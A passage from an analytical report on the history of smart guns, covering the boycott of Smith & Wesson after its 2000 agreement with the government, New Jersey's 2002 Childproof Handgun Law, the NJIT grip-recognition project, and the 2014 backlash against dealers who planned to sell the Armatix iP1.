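That probably understates the boycott's effect, because the slump was entirely in pistols. Revolvers were 59% of Smith & Wesson's output but only 18% of everyone else's, so the company should have fared better than its rivals in 2001. If it had kept its 2000 share of the pistol and revolver markets, it would have made about 190,000 handguns, or 34,000 more than it did. By this measure, the slump explains only about half of the fall in its output. Its revolver output dropped by some 38,000 while Ruger's rose by almost 39,000, which suggests that buyers switched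 brands, though Ruger's output may have risen for other reasons.

The company's share of pistol production rose slightly, from 9.4% to 10.1%, which is odd if people were boycotting everything it made. This may be because the boycott began in March 2000, so the starting figure, for that year, already includes any damage from more than nine months of it. The trade journalist Robert Hausman gives the company's pistol output as 133,477, apparently for 1998, which would mean that it fell by about a third by 2000. Some of that fall must have come before the agreement.

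The two measures of the slump also give a rough estimate of what the boycott cost in dollars. Smith & Wesson's sales fell by $41 million. If they would otherwise have fallen 25%, like those of the other makers, the boycott cost the company about $13 million in sales. If they would have fallen only 14%, as its mix of revolvers and pistols suggests, the boycott cost it about $26 million. Both estimates apply a slump measured between 2000 and 2001 to accounts that mostly cover an earlier period. If Feldman was right that demand sagged after the change of president, the general slump had less time to affect those accounts, and the boycott cost more than either estimate.

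The lost sales hurt profits disproportionately. Gross profit, the money left after the cost of making the goods, fell from $30.8 million to $7.5 million. The company lost $57.6 million in the year to April 2001, up from $226,270 the year before. Of the $57.6 million, $29 million was a reduction in the book value of its goodwill, which used no cash. Shultz had left by September 2000. In October the company laid off about 125 workers, leaving about 670.

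The boycott seems unlikely to have cost Smith & Wesson first place among handgun makers. The Associated Press also reports that Ruger overtook it as the largest in the summer of 2000, and HUD had called Smith & Wesson the largest when it announced the deal. But the Violence Policy Center (2000) pointed out that the company was already second in ATF's figures for 1998.

In May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona start-up with five employees that made trigger locks. Of that, $5 million was due at once and the rest a year later. Saf-T-Hammer also guaranteed a $30 million note that Smith & Wesson owed to Tomkins, according to Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002). Tomkins had bought the company for $112.5 million in 1987. The sale price is a poor measure of the boycott's effect, because the buyer also took on the company's exposure to the lawsuits, and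 Tomkins had wanted to sell before the boycott started.

### The part smart guns played

Smith & Wesson's sales "plummeted after it pledged to install safety devices," as the Associated Press put it, but most objections at the time were to other parts of the agreement. NRA-ILA published a list of 14 effects the agreement would have on consumers, dealers and manufacturers. The list covers limits on multiple purchases, compulsory safety tests, gun shows, magazines, insurance and the digital record of each gun's fired casing, which NRA-ILA considered a back door to registration. Smart guns come up once, in a complaint that makers would have to support legislation on developing them. The list omits both the 36-month deadline and the 2% of revenue, unless a general complaint about "unproven design standards" covers them.

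Other critics had similar priorities. *What No One Bothered To Tell You* (Snyder, 2000), a long critique for readers of American Handgunner, has section headings for magazines, cheap handguns, dealer requirements, registration and cost, but none for smart guns. *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* (Kopel, 2000), a gun-rights lawyer's commentary, attacks the magazine limit and the exemption that let police still get guns that did not meet the rules. The exemption made it look as if officials would not accept the design standards for their own officers. Jannuzzo is the only important figure on record as objecting to the technology itself, and he did so in private, arguing about whether it could work.

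The company's behaviour before and after the agreement is better evidence of what caused the boycott than any list of complaints. Smith & Wesson had already spent several years supplying trigger locks with its handguns and working on smart guns, and neither had led to a boycott on anything like this scale. In December 2000, during the boycott, Remington agreed to share smart-gun technology with Smith & Wesson. The new owners continued the project, and by 2002 they had filed more than 20 patents on an electronic smart gun, which they described openly in their annual report. The National Institute of Justice funded most of the work. Yet sales rose by 8% in the year to April 2002, to $76.5 million, and RSR was once again the company's largest commercial distributor. Some of the recovery came from a new line of imported Walther pistols, but customers and dealers were willing to return to a company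 that was developing a smart gun.

This does not show that they would have bought a smart gun, since Smith & Wesson never put its own on sale. Smart guns did matter to the dispute. The 36-month deadline turned a research project into a commitment to the government, and the dealer code might have spread that commitment to other makers. Gun owners had feared since the Colt affair that a prototype would lead to a requirement, and now a signed agreement contained a requirement. But they would have had plenty to object to even if the agreement had left smart guns out.

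The dealer code was probably a bigger cause, and Smith & Wesson tried to stop it from being one. Within weeks the company posted an annotated copy of the agreement on its website, and a forum user shared it with other gun owners (dZ, 2000, *Never Buy Another S&W II, S&W responds to contract*). The company wrote that the clause on magazines, assault weapons and design criteria applied only to Smith & Wesson products. It gave the gun-show rule a similarly narrow reading. It also noted that its guns already met many of the design rules and that it had been working on smart-gun technology for several years.

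The reading is hard to reconcile with the text. The clause covered the magazines and assault weapons in a dealer's shop "regardless of the date of manufacture," and Smith & Wesson did not make all of them. The Violence Policy Center, which had opposed Colt's smart gun, concluded that the agreement had been a sham. Its policy director said in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) that the company had wanted something for nothing and had got it.

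The company's worst year came after the clarification, which suggests that the dealer code was not the only grievance. Some dealers may not have trusted an interpretation that the government had not signed, but many gun owners probably objected to Smith & Wesson making any deal with the Clinton administration. The NRA accused the company of running up "the white flag of surrender" and leaving its competitors to carry on the fight. On the forum that reposted the New York Times report, one gun owner insisted that individual customers were forcing dealers to drop the brand, and others called for the boycott to continue until the company suffered for what it had done. A few posts cannot represent gun owners in general, but they are consistent with the boycott continuing after the terms were rewritten and apparently ending because the company's owner and the government changed.

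### How the agreement lapsed

Smith & Wesson got little in return for signing. Chicago, Cleveland, New Orleans and several other places had refused from the start to drop their suits. By May 2001 only Boston had dismissed the company from its case, according to the Los Angeles Times. It did so under a separate settlement that also contained the 2% commitment to smart guns. About 20 suits against the industry were still pending. The housing authorities' suit, the main federal threat, had never been filed.

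Other gun makers had decided to wait for the presidential election. Cuomo recalled that they expected George W. Bush to give them immunity from the suits if he won, which would make an agreement pointless. They were largely right. His administration abandoned the agreement in 2001, and nobody had enforced it. Sturm, Ruger later said that the parties had withdrawn it by mutual consent. When March 2003 arrived, Smith & Wesson had no obligation to the federal government to put smart-gun technology in its new designs. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers broad protection from the kind of lawsuits that had led Shultz to negotiate.

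## New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law, 2002 to 2013

The federal commitment to smart guns had lapsed by 2002, but New Jersey was about to pass the kind of law gun owners had feared since Colt showed its first prototype. Jacob Locicero, the father of a murder victim, had taken the idea to Loretta Weinberg, a Democratic assemblywoman, about six years earlier. According to Fox News' *New Jersey Smart Gun Legislation Enacted*, Republicans blocked the bill for years in the Assembly, the lower house, whose speaker called it "intellectually vacuous". After Democrats took control, the Assembly passed it in November 2002 by 47 votes to 11, with 19 abstentions. Governor James McGreevey signed it on 23 December.

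New Jersey became the first state to require smart guns, although nobody was selling one yet. The Childproof Handgun Law was a conditional mandate, meaning its requirement would take effect only after a smart gun arrived on the American market.

### What the law required

The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* defines a personalized handgun as one that only "an authorized or recognized user" can fire. The limiting technology must be built in when the gun is first made, work automatically and not be easy to deactivate. Radio tags, fingerprint readers and magnetic codes all qualify in principle, but a gun that uses one of them could still fail the definition. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014) concluded that the iP1 did not meet it.

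The attorney general also had to find that the gun met the reliability standard its maker used for ordinary handguns or, if the maker had none, the industry's usual standard. This requirement may have protected buyers less than it seems to, because ordinary handguns don't check who is using them, so there is no reason for their standards to measure false rejections. The attorney general could have counted a false rejection as a malfunction, but the law did not explicitly require it.

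From June 2003, the attorney general had to report every six months on whether personalized handguns were available for retail sale. The law treated them as available once a manufacturer had delivered one production model, not a prototype, to a licensed wholesaler or retailer in any state. No customer had to buy one, though later accounts often describe the first sale as the condition.

The law's deadlines would begin to run only when the attorney general reported the delivery. The table shows what would have followed if the attorney general had reported it on 1 June 2010.

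| Step | Wait under the law | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general reports that a personalized handgun is available | none | 1 June 2010 |
| Attorney general tells the State Police to list the approved models | until the first day of the 24th month after the report | 1 June 2012 |
| State Police deliver the list | up to six months | between 1 June and 1 December 2012 |
| Dealers may no longer sell other handguns | until the first day of the sixth month after the list | between 1 December 2012 and 1 June 2013 |

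The ban would therefore have begun between 30 months and three years after the report, depending on how quickly the State Police produced the list, which explains why later accounts disagree. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) and Pico's *Personalized Handgun Law Backfires* (2017) give 30 months. The summary in the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 101* (2019), the bill that repealed most of the law, gives three years. The NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom gave three years in *New Jersey* (2015) and 30 months in *Proposed N.J. Smart-Gun Mandate* (2015). Some writers may have added the 24 months to the six months for the list and overlooked the final wait. Three years is the safer figure, since the State Police had no duty to finish early. Reports came only twice a year, so the wait from the delivery could have been longer.

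Once the ban began, it would be a crime for a licensed manufacturer or dealer to sell a handgun in New Jersey, or bring one into the state, unless the gun was personalized or an antique. The law did not cover rifles or shotguns, and people could keep the handguns they already owned, so the NRA's chief lobbyist, Chris Cox, was wrong to say in NRA-ILA's *Statement by NRA Chief Lobbyist Chris Cox on New Jersey 'Smart Gun'* (2002) that the measure would ban all existing firearms. But anyone shopping for a new handgun might have found only one approved model. NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Legislative Update* (2002) warned that the ban would remain even if the maker withdrew that model, and the law as passed contained no clause to lift the ban.

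The law exempted police officers, other armed officials, the armed forces and handguns for certain sanctioned shooting matches. The police exemption could end only if a seven-member commission of police officers, a sheriff, a prosecutor and a firearms instructor agreed. The commission would meet at least once a year to consider whether smart guns were good enough for police work, with "due regard to the safety of law enforcement officers". The law created no similar body to represent private buyers. An earlier bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 2887*, would have created a commission to study the effects of a mandate on handgun sales, crime and accidents, but the 2002 law did not include one.

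### What supporters and opponents expected

The sponsors hoped the law would lead companies to develop smart guns. A company has to spend millions of dollars developing one before it knows whether anyone will buy it. Under the law, once a suitable gun reached a dealer, almost everyone buying a new handgun in New Jersey would have to choose a smart one. That guaranteed market would give investors a reason to fund development. MPR News reports that Weinberg wanted to spur "research, development and manufacture". Bryan Miller, who ran the campaign group Ceasefire New Jersey, predicted at the signing that the law would soon change how the industry designed its guns.

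Miller later regretted the waiting period, which he had accepted as a compromise to get the law passed. In *A Jersey mystery*, a WHYY radio report made after the December 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, he said that gun companies knew how to make smart guns but refused to, so that the ban would never begin. He also recalled that the wait was to start when smart guns were "widely available". The law required much less than that. If it had required wide availability, no single company could have set off the ban alone.

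Cox objected that the technology did not exist, but the mandate was conditional and would not take effect until it did. Reliability was a stronger objection. A spokeswoman for the Association of New Jersey Rifle and Pistol Clubs compared smart guns to computers that crash. Its director, Scott Bach, later asked what would happen if a spouse needed the gun, or if an attacker injured the hand that unlocks it. Designers can let the owner enrol a spouse or a second hand, but the owner has to think of it beforehand.

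The police exemption gave opponents their most effective argument. The NRA asked why the law exempted police if the technology was so smart. Kopel, a gun-rights lawyer, raised the same objection he had made to a similar exemption in the Smith & Wesson agreement. Supporters could answer that police and parents face different risks, but it was hard to explain why police could wait for proof that the technology worked and private buyers could not, since Sandia had originally studied it for police.

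Kopel also objected that the sale of a single model anywhere in the country would trigger a ban on thousands of others. This objection holds even if the first smart gun is excellent, because a small pistol that suits one buyer may be useless to another who wants a different calibre. The law did not require a choice of models on the approved list.

### The cost of selling first

The law's trigger gave gun owners across the country a reason to care about one company's product launch. A delivery to a shop in California could end the sale of ordinary handguns in New Jersey three years later. Owners outside New Jersey would lose nothing directly, but many saw such laws as a step towards restrictions on them too. Legislators in other states were already considering similar bills.

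Opponents also had an unusually good chance of success because New Jersey's ban had no fixed starting date. They could postpone it for as long as they kept every qualifying gun away from dealers. They had to act before the first delivery, because withdrawing the gun after the attorney general's report would not stop the ban. Gun-control advocates told WHYY that they might push for a fixed date instead. Boycotting the first company to sell a smart gun would then not have delayed the ban, but if no reliable smart gun had existed by that date, dealers would have had almost no handguns to sell.

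This could change a manufacturer's decision. For example, a company might already sell ordinary handguns and have a smart gun ready. The table shows how launching it before anyone else would change the company's profit over five years. All the figures are made up, including the assumptions that a boycott would cost the company $20 million and that the law raises the chance of a boycott from 5% to 40%.

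| Change in profit, $ million | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Smart guns sold to people who want one | +4 | +4 |
| Extra smart guns sold in New Jersey because of the ban | 0 | +3 |
| Ordinary handguns it can no longer sell in New Jersey | 0 | −2 |
| Result if there is no boycott | +4 | +5 |
| Expected cost of a boycott | −1 | −8 |
| Expected result | +3 | −3 |

If nobody boycotts the company, the law makes the launch more profitable, as the sponsors intended. Once the risk of a boycott is included, the law turns an expected gain of $3 million into an expected loss of $3 million. With these figures, the law discourages the launch if it raises the chance of a boycott above 10%, and the company expects to lose money if the chance is above 25%. The assumed boycott cost of $20 million is high but not unreasonable. The boycott of Smith & Wesson probably cost it between $13 million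 and $26 million in a year, though that is lost sales rather than lost profit.

The company would do better if a rival went first. It would still lose $2 million on ordinary handguns in New Jersey, but it would have about three years to release its own smart gun. If it then made $3 million from willing buyers and took half of the extra New Jersey sales, it would gain $2.5 million overall. Gun owners would also have less reason to boycott it, because the rival's gun would already have triggered the ban. If every manufacturer reasons this way, they will all wait for a rival and none will sell a smart gun.

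A start-up that makes only smart guns has no ordinary gun sales to lose, so it stands to gain more from the law than an established gunmaker does. But it needs shops to stock its product, and gun owners can pressure those shops immediately. The customers the law guarantees are three years away, and the start-up might run out of money before then.

### The grip-recognition project

The state also paid for research. Donald Sebastian's team at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), a public university in Newark, had been developing its grip-recognition gun since 1999. Michael Recce, who invented the method, believed that the way a person squeezes a gun while pulling the trigger is as distinctive as a signature. According to Greene, the idea drew on handwriting research at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Sensors in the handle turn the pressure into small electrical charges, which software checks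 for a match.

CBS News' *Guns That Know Their Owners* describes a plan for buyers to have the grip programmed at a gun shop or police range by firing practice shots. In Popular Science's *Can A Smarter Gun Prevent A Massacre?*, Sebastian said that a private buyer of a used gun would, in theory, need a licensed dealer to reauthorize it. This would make stolen guns harder to use, but it would also give dealers or police a say in who could fire the gun, which most other designs leave to the owner.

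When McGreevey signed the law, NJIT's researchers thought they could develop a viable prototype in about two years with another $4 million to $5 million. The National Institute of Justice made its first award, of $1,133,941, in fiscal year 2004. By 2013 the federal government had provided about $4 million, on top of at least $1.5 million from the state. The money was close to what the researchers had asked for, but it came over nine years.

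Early results looked promising. NJIT's *Spotlight* (2005) describes a demonstration at a police firing range in Bayonne, where a gun with 16 sensors, wired to a separate processor box, recognized users about 90% of the time. By the end of 2005, Sebastian reported one failure in 100 trigger pulls, according to Popular Science's *A Smart Shooter?* (2005). He was aiming for one in 10,000 and expected a commercial version by 2008.

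The project fell far short of that goal. In 2007 Live Science's *Shot Stopper* put the gun's accuracy at 98% to 99%. Greene's 2013 review gives about 97% for recognizing authorized users and 98% for rejecting others, based on tests with a small number of people. Around the same time, Sebastian told WHYY the figure was above 99%. The tests may have differed, so the gun did not necessarily get worse, but there is little sign of progress after 2005. At a 97% recognition rate, the gun would reject an authorized user three times in every 100 attempts, which is 30 to 300 times as often as ordinary guns fail mechanically, by Sebastian's estimate.

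Besides recognizing the user's grip, the gun needed an electronic lock, which the first three prototypes built with federal money lacked. Each could fire one shot, and a light showed whether the gun had recognized the user. The lock the team added after 2008 drained a nine-volt battery in about ten rounds. A spring made from a metal that changes shape when heated cut the power use enough for more than 100 rounds, but the electronics still took up space meant for ammunition. A later version held five rounds. The team also tried adding face recognition, which ran on a desktop computer.

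Recce said in an Arizona Daily Star article that this was "an engineering problem, not a scientific problem". But NJIT had expected a manufacturer to take over the engineering needed for mass production. It approached Taurus, a maker of ordinary handguns, and in 2003 signed an agreement with Metal Storm, an Australian company that was developing an electronically fired pistol. Metal Storm was due to take over the technology in January 2006, but both companies eventually declined to take part.

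Greene does not say why investors stayed away. Sebastian told WHYY that the project had suffered because one side saw smart guns as a plot to make firearms unreliable or unaffordable, while the other perhaps hoped they would become a stealthy form of gun control. According to Popular Science, the project said it had lost its public funding and that private investors did not believe gun-rights activists would ever allow the product. If so, the guaranteed market had not reassured them. But a false-rejection rate of around 3% would also have been reason enough not to invest.

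WHYY also reported that the money had run out, but Greene listed the project as still active in June 2013. NJIT was planning five new guns with an Army research centre, and the target was now one failure in 1,000. The new target allowed ten times as many failures as the goal Sebastian had set in 2005, but it counted jams and misfires as well as false rejections.

### Other developers and other states

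Two established manufacturers kept working on smart guns after the law passed, both with federal money. Smith & Wesson received about $3.7 million between 2000 and 2005 and tried PIN codes, fingerprints and a sensor that identified people by how their skin reflected light. It proposed 50 prototypes but produced two, because it could not fit the electronics into the gun reliably.

FN Manufacturing, the American subsidiary of a Belgian gun maker, received $2.6 million between 2000 and 2006 to develop a police pistol that worked with a ring. FN wanted the gun to recognize authorized users at least 99.95% of the time. The prototypes made no errors in 150 attempts, which Greene counts as meeting the goal. This is weak evidence, because a gun that wrongly rejected its user 1% of the time would still have about a 22% chance of passing the same test. FN also found that a blow to the side of the gun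 could defeat the lock, and that recognition took more than 0.6 seconds, so the gun worked erratically if the user moved too fast. FN stopped work on the pistol when the funding ended.

Stevenson blames New Jersey's law, which would have banned other guns, for provoking boycotts and driving the industry away from smart guns, but the dates support only part of this account. Gun owners boycotted Colt and Smith & Wesson before the law passed, and Colt and iGun had already given up on smart guns. The two manufacturers that continued had technical problems that no change in the law would have solved. Some of the hostility also predated the law. Steve Morton, a Connecticut entrepreneur who abandoned his own smart gun more than a decade before he spoke to WHYY, said he had faced ridicule and harassment.

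Supporters hoped that other states would follow New Jersey. Legislators had introduced similar bills in New York, Ohio, Tennessee and Congress by the time McGreevey signed the law, and in 2004 two of New Jersey's members of Congress, Frank Lautenberg and William Pascrell, announced plans for a federal version. Similar laws in more states would have guaranteed smart guns a larger market, but one delivery of smart guns would then have put more sales of ordinary handguns at risk. The NRA tried to deter legislators from voting for such bills. NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Passes "Smart Gun" Bill* (2002) accused three Democratic assemblymen of breaking promises to oppose the bill and asked for volunteers to help unseat them. New Jersey's law was still unique a decade later, according to WHYY.

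By then, smaller companies were also developing smart guns, but two of them were working on products that could not have triggered the law. Safe Gun Technology, in Georgia, was fitting a fingerprint reader to a shotgun, and the law covered only handguns. TriggerSmart, an Irish start-up, planned to sell a replacement part for existing guns, and the law required the technology to be built in when the gun was first made. Greene left politics out of his review, so he does not discuss whether the law influenced either choice.

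The two companies closest to selling smart guns in the United States both planned to sell pistols. In June 2013 Kodiak was taking orders for its fingerprint pistol, for delivery later that year. Armatix, which said it had already sold the iP1 in Europe and Asia, was seeking approval to sell it in the United States.

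## The Armatix iP1 and the shops that dropped it, 2014 to 2017

By mid-2013 Armatix had the federal and state approvals it needed to sell the iP1 in all 50 states. Over the next year two gun shops, one near Los Angeles and one in a suburb of Washington, prepared to sell it. Both gave up within weeks of the news getting out, the second in about a day. Neither decision was a response to poor sales, so the episodes are evidence of what protesters could do to dealers, and only indirect evidence of what buyers wanted.

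### A .22 pistol and a watch

The fullest account of the gun and both shops is Parloff's *Smart guns* (2015), a feature in Fortune. Bernd Dietel, who co-owned a German company that made electronic door locks, began thinking about gun locks after a school massacre in Erfurt in 2002 and founded Armatix two years later. Ernst Mauch, who designed the iP1, joined in 2006 after more than 30 years at the gun maker Heckler & Koch. He had once testified in an American lawsuit over a teenager who killed a friend with one of that company's pistols, and he remembered asking the lawyers how a gun was supposed to identify who was handling it.

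To use the iP1, the owner enters a five-digit PIN on the watch, which can then unlock the gun for up to eight hours. When the owner grips the pistol within 10 inches of the watch (Greene's earlier figure was 15), a receiver in the gun detects the watch's radio signal, the firing pin is unblocked, and a light turns green. If the watch is out of range, the trigger only clicks. The pistol runs on two AAA batteries, which Armatix said would last for about 5,000 shots, with a warning light for the last third. A flat battery leaves the gun locked, whereas Colt had designed its police pistol to arm itself if the electronics failed.

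Armatix designed the gun for young parents who wanted protection but were afraid to keep a firearm near children. A .22 is light and has little recoil, which suits a beginner. But many gun owners consider the cartridge too weak for self-defence, and the iP1 cost far more than other pistols that fire it. The table compares its price, including the watch, with prices that NRA-ILA collected for ordinary .22s and the Washington Post's figure for a larger Glock.

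| Pistol | Calibre | Price | Price of iP1 and watch as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armatix iP1 ($1,399) with watch ($399) | .22 | $1,798 | – |
| Walther P22 | .22 | $319 | 5.6 |
| Browning Buckmark | .22 | $349 | 5.2 |
| Smith & Wesson M&P22 | .22 | $379 | 4.7 |
| Ruger SR22 | .22 | $379 | 4.7 |
| Glock | .40 | about $600 | 3.0 |

### Oak Tree Gun Club, November 2013 to March 2014

Armatix hired Belinda Padilla, a former sales director at AT&T, to run its American business. She moved her office to the Oak Tree Gun Club in Newhall, north of Los Angeles, and set up a shooting range there with Armatix signs. Padilla says James Mitchell, the club's owner, wanted exclusive rights to sell the iP1 in California. She declined but gave him a right of first refusal. On 29 November 2013, the day after Thanksgiving, scores of customers lined up to try the gun, and Padilla says nearly all of them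 filled in a form asking to be told when it arrived.

The iP1 went on sale in mid-February, according to Padilla. On 17 February the Washington Post announced the country's first smart gun. Mitchell told the paper that the gun "could revolutionize the gun industry".

Customers and gun-rights activists attacked the club online almost immediately. The Post's second story, which also ran in the Press Herald, quotes a Facebook user who called the club's people "anti-gunners" and promised never to set foot in "this dump" again. A Yelp reviewer urged anyone who cared about the Second Amendment to shoot elsewhere, and another critic wrote that Oak Tree owed New Jersey an apology. Grand View Outdoors' *California gun store bails on smart gun after complaints* quotes a complaint that the club had let a company test "anti-American technology" on its premises.

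The club denied ever offering the gun. On 3 March the holder of its retail licence, who signed as Betsy James, posted a statement on Facebook. A regular customer copied it into a blog post, *Oak Tree Gun Club and Armatix* (2014). James wrote that the technology Mitchell had praised was a range system that used sensors to establish safe shooting angles, and that the club had never agreed to buy it. She added that Armatix held its own licence to import guns.

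This is hard to believe given what Mitchell had told the Post. Its reporter, Mike Rosenwald, answered the denials by publishing longer extracts from the interview, which survive in tnet.hk's *The smart-gun controversy at Oak Tree Gun Club* (2014). Mitchell said that the club had been helping to introduce "the gun" for about a year, and described it as a normal gun that goes in a gun cabinet. Rosenwald also printed photographs of an iP1 in the shop's cabinet. Mitchell later told Fortune that someone from Armatix had staged the picture. The Post's caption credits one of the photographs to Padilla, which fits part of Mitchell's story, but she told Fortune that an Oak Tree employee had emailed her a picture of the gun tagged for sale. Even without the photographs, the interview shows that the club had planned to sell the pistol, though nobody has reported a sale.

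It is also unclear how long the club resisted the pressure. Padilla says a friend rang two or three days after the first Post story to say her signs were gone, and she arrived to find her blue range painted green. But the blogging customer, who shot at Oak Tree several times a week, first noticed that the signs were gone on 12 March. On 11 March he was still urging the club to send Armatix away when its lease ended. Padilla's account may place the events closer together than they were, or the club may have cleared the range first and removed the other signs later.

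Some activists targeted Padilla personally. Someone posted her mobile number on a forum for gun enthusiasts, and someone else posted photographs of the place where she had a post office box, with an arrow pointing to a blurred woman and the question "Belinda?" R3d M3rcury's *"Smart" Gun Seller Gets the Wrong Kind of Online Attention* quotes these details from an April 2014 New York Times report.

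### Engage Armament, 30 April to 2 May 2014

Padilla's next dealer was Andy Raymond, co-owner of Engage Armament in Rockville, Maryland, who sold and customized assault-style rifles and admired Mauch's work. Raymond knew what had happened in California. He said he agreed to offer the iP1 because Maryland's strict gun laws had hurt his business and he hoped the pistol would attract customers who worried about safety. He also thought it hypocritical for gun-rights defenders to say that any gun should be prohibited. On 30 April he was still hoping for a better reception than Oak Tree's. "If the same reaction happens here, we'll be out of business," he said, according to ABA Journal's *Maryland gun dealer drops plan to sell 'smart gun'*.

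The reaction on Thursday 1 May was worse. Gun blogs spread the news, and callers and emailers denounced Raymond as a traitor and a communist. Keyes' NPR report *Under Fire, Maryland Dealer Drops Plans To Sell Smart Gun* quotes a user of the forum MDShooters who called the sale "counterproductive for our battle", while others pointed to New Jersey's law. Raymond taped an interview with MSNBC's Chris Hayes defending the sale, but reversed himself before it could air. That night he recorded a video at his shop counter, with a bottle of whiskey beside him, and apologized to the people of New Jersey, saying he had not known that he would be "screwing" them over. He stayed in the shop until 3 a.m. in case someone tried to burn it down, and came back at 6 to stand guard. On Friday he took the video down.

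The Post's account, which Central Maine reprinted, describes two threats. One caller told a member of Raymond's staff that somebody would burn the store down before it could sell the gun. Another told Raymond, "You're gonna get what's coming to you," which he took as a death threat. Raymond replied in the video that he would shoot anyone who came after him, his girlfriend or his dog.

Some gun-rights supporters doubted these reports. The Truth About Guns, a pro-gun blog, put "alleged" in brackets before "death threats", complained that the Post had not said who made them or when, and asked for proof. This was reasonable because the press had only the shop's word for what the callers said, and "what's coming to you" could mean a boycott. The arson threat was more specific, and Raymond acted as if he believed it. He had also just given up a sale he had publicly defended, even though doing so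 hurt his pride somewhat. One MdShooters user who knew the community wrote that he had no doubt gun owners were responsible.

The evidence of threats at Oak Tree is weaker. Fortune later reported that both dealers had received death threats, and the Otago Daily Times mentions "protests and threats" in California. But the Post's story on the Oak Tree backlash describes only angry posts and calls to stay away.

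Reports from that week mention hundreds of calls and emails, but four years later, in WHYY's *That time a Second Amendment advocate agreed to sell a 'smart gun'*, Raymond put the number at perhaps 4,000 in a day. He gave no figure for the business he lost. He said that some customers had never come back and that people who had known him as a staunch defender of the Second Amendment now took him for "some kind of anti-gun gun dealer". He also said he would rather be shot by the iP1 than try to sell it again. Withdrawing the gun within a day had not restored his reputation, so other dealers could conclude that it was safer never to agree to sell one.

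### Fear of New Jersey's mandate

Protesters at both shops worried that a sale would trigger a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey about three years later. They also expected other states to copy the law. This fear was reasonable, since the California Senate had passed a similar measure in 2013 and Representative John Tierney of Massachusetts had introduced a federal one.

In May 2014 the Brady Center, a national gun-control group, and its local chapter sued to make New Jersey's acting attorney general report on whether smart guns were available. They claimed the state had stopped issuing the required reports in 2003, according to Courthouse News. Kopel (2014) pointed out that a report that the law's conditions had been met would start the countdown. The protests began before the suit, so it didn't cause them, but it shows that the law's supporters meant to use it.

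The protesters tried to prevent a sale, but the law's condition was delivery to a dealer. If the iP1 in Oak Tree's cabinet was a production model that Armatix had delivered to the licensed shop, and if it qualified as a personalized handgun, the condition had been met before the protests began. Making Oak Tree remove the gun could not undo the delivery. The protesters could still discourage the next dealer and the next manufacturer, and they did so very effectively.

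New Jersey ruled in November 2014 that the iP1 did not count under the mandate, so opposition should have faded after that if fear of the mandate fully explained it. There is only a little evidence on whether it did. In January 2015 a Nebraska gunsmith called Doug began selling the pistol to other dealers through a website, and four months later he was still in business and said he had sold some. But he would not give Fortune his surname or his town because he feared for his main business. The law was also still in force, so a different smart gun could have triggered it. Parloff concludes that the law "was never the whole issue", because gun groups had opposed the technology before anyone proposed the law. The gun industry had objected by 1994, three years before Weinberg introduced her bill, but the complaints about the iP1 were mostly about New Jersey, and Raymond chose to apologize to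 its residents.

### Distrust of the electronics

Gun owners also doubted that the pistol would work. The most detailed evidence comes from its critics. In May 2014, NRA staff secretly tested an iP1 at an undisclosed range. *What's So Smart About This Gun?* (America's 1st Freedom, 2014), Frank Winn's review, reports that his team needed about 20 minutes to pair the gun with its watch, even with help from an Armatix-trained technician, though he expected pairing to be quicker normally. A cold start took at least seven button presses and about 12 seconds. Fortune reports that the watch activates in less than half a second, which probably describes the radio link after the owner has entered the PIN. An owner could avoid the 12 seconds by unlocking the watch at bedtime, but would then lose the PIN's protection.

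The pistol also misfired often in the NRA's tests. No tester fired more than nine shots in a row without a failure, and some had three or four misfires in a single magazine. Three misfires in ten shots is equivalent to about 180 in 600 rounds, yet California, which allows no more than six failures in 600, approved the iP1 for sale. Mauch claimed that he designed to a standard of 10 failures in 10,000 and had tested the pistol with more than 250,000 rounds. A gun in working order could not produce both sets of results, so the NRA may have had a faulty one, or one that was sensitive to the type of ammunition, although its testers tried several brands. Raymond, who wanted to like the iP1, also found that it jammed easily, and he blamed Armatix for not supplying the right ammunition.

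Winn called the pistol disappointing but said this was "not because of the technology". Buyers still had reason to be cautious about the iP1, but the test is weaker evidence against smart guns in general.

Another worry, which had some basis, was that somebody else might be able to switch the gun off. Armatix's patent documents describe ways to disable a gun from a distance, and the range system at Oak Tree stopped a pistol fitted with an add-on from firing unless it pointed towards the targets. Armatix said that system protected against stray shots and suicides by people renting guns. Winn thought that if any outsider could disable a firearm, the right to bear arms would be "utterly moot". Nothing in the reports suggests that Armatix could remotely disable a pistol that a customer had taken home, but an owner had no easy way of checking.

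In 2017 a security researcher defeated the iP1's lock, a result that Wired published and International Sportsman's *Researcher Exposes "Smart Gun" Flaws* summarized.

Few of the comments reporters quoted from the two shops' critics mention reliability. As with Colt's pistol, anyone who distrusted the gun could decline to buy it, so distrust of the electronics better explains why the iP1 might have sold poorly than why people phoned Raymond to abuse him.

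### Price and calibre

The same is true of the gun's poor value. Lawrence Keane, general counsel of the NSSF, called the price "astronomical" and said that people typically used .22 ammunition for target practice and small game. Mauch answered that parents could decide what a child's safety was worth. Some parents might have paid, but they could also have bought a $319 pistol and spent part of the remaining $1,479 on a very good safe.

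Keane explained on the NSSF's blog that its members had their own reason to be wary. If a manufacturer put the technology in one model, lawyers for accident victims could argue that all its other models were defective for lacking it. Established gun makers would face this risk even if smart guns were reliable and popular and no state required them. The risk did not apply to Armatix, which sold no ordinary pistols, and protesters at the shops had no reason to care about it.

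The iP1's drawbacks make its sales almost useless as a measure of demand. The customers who filled in forms at Oak Tree had tried the gun at a special event and were asking to hear about a shipment, not committing to pay $1,798. The Nebraska dealer would not say how many he had sold. Forgotten Weapons, a site on firearms history, later wrote that the pistol had never seen "significant commercial sale" and suggested that the only examples in the country were those brought in for marketing, but Doug's sales contradict the second claim. A cheaper 9mm smart gun might have sold much better, or the same opponents might have stopped it too.

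### What the NRA said and did

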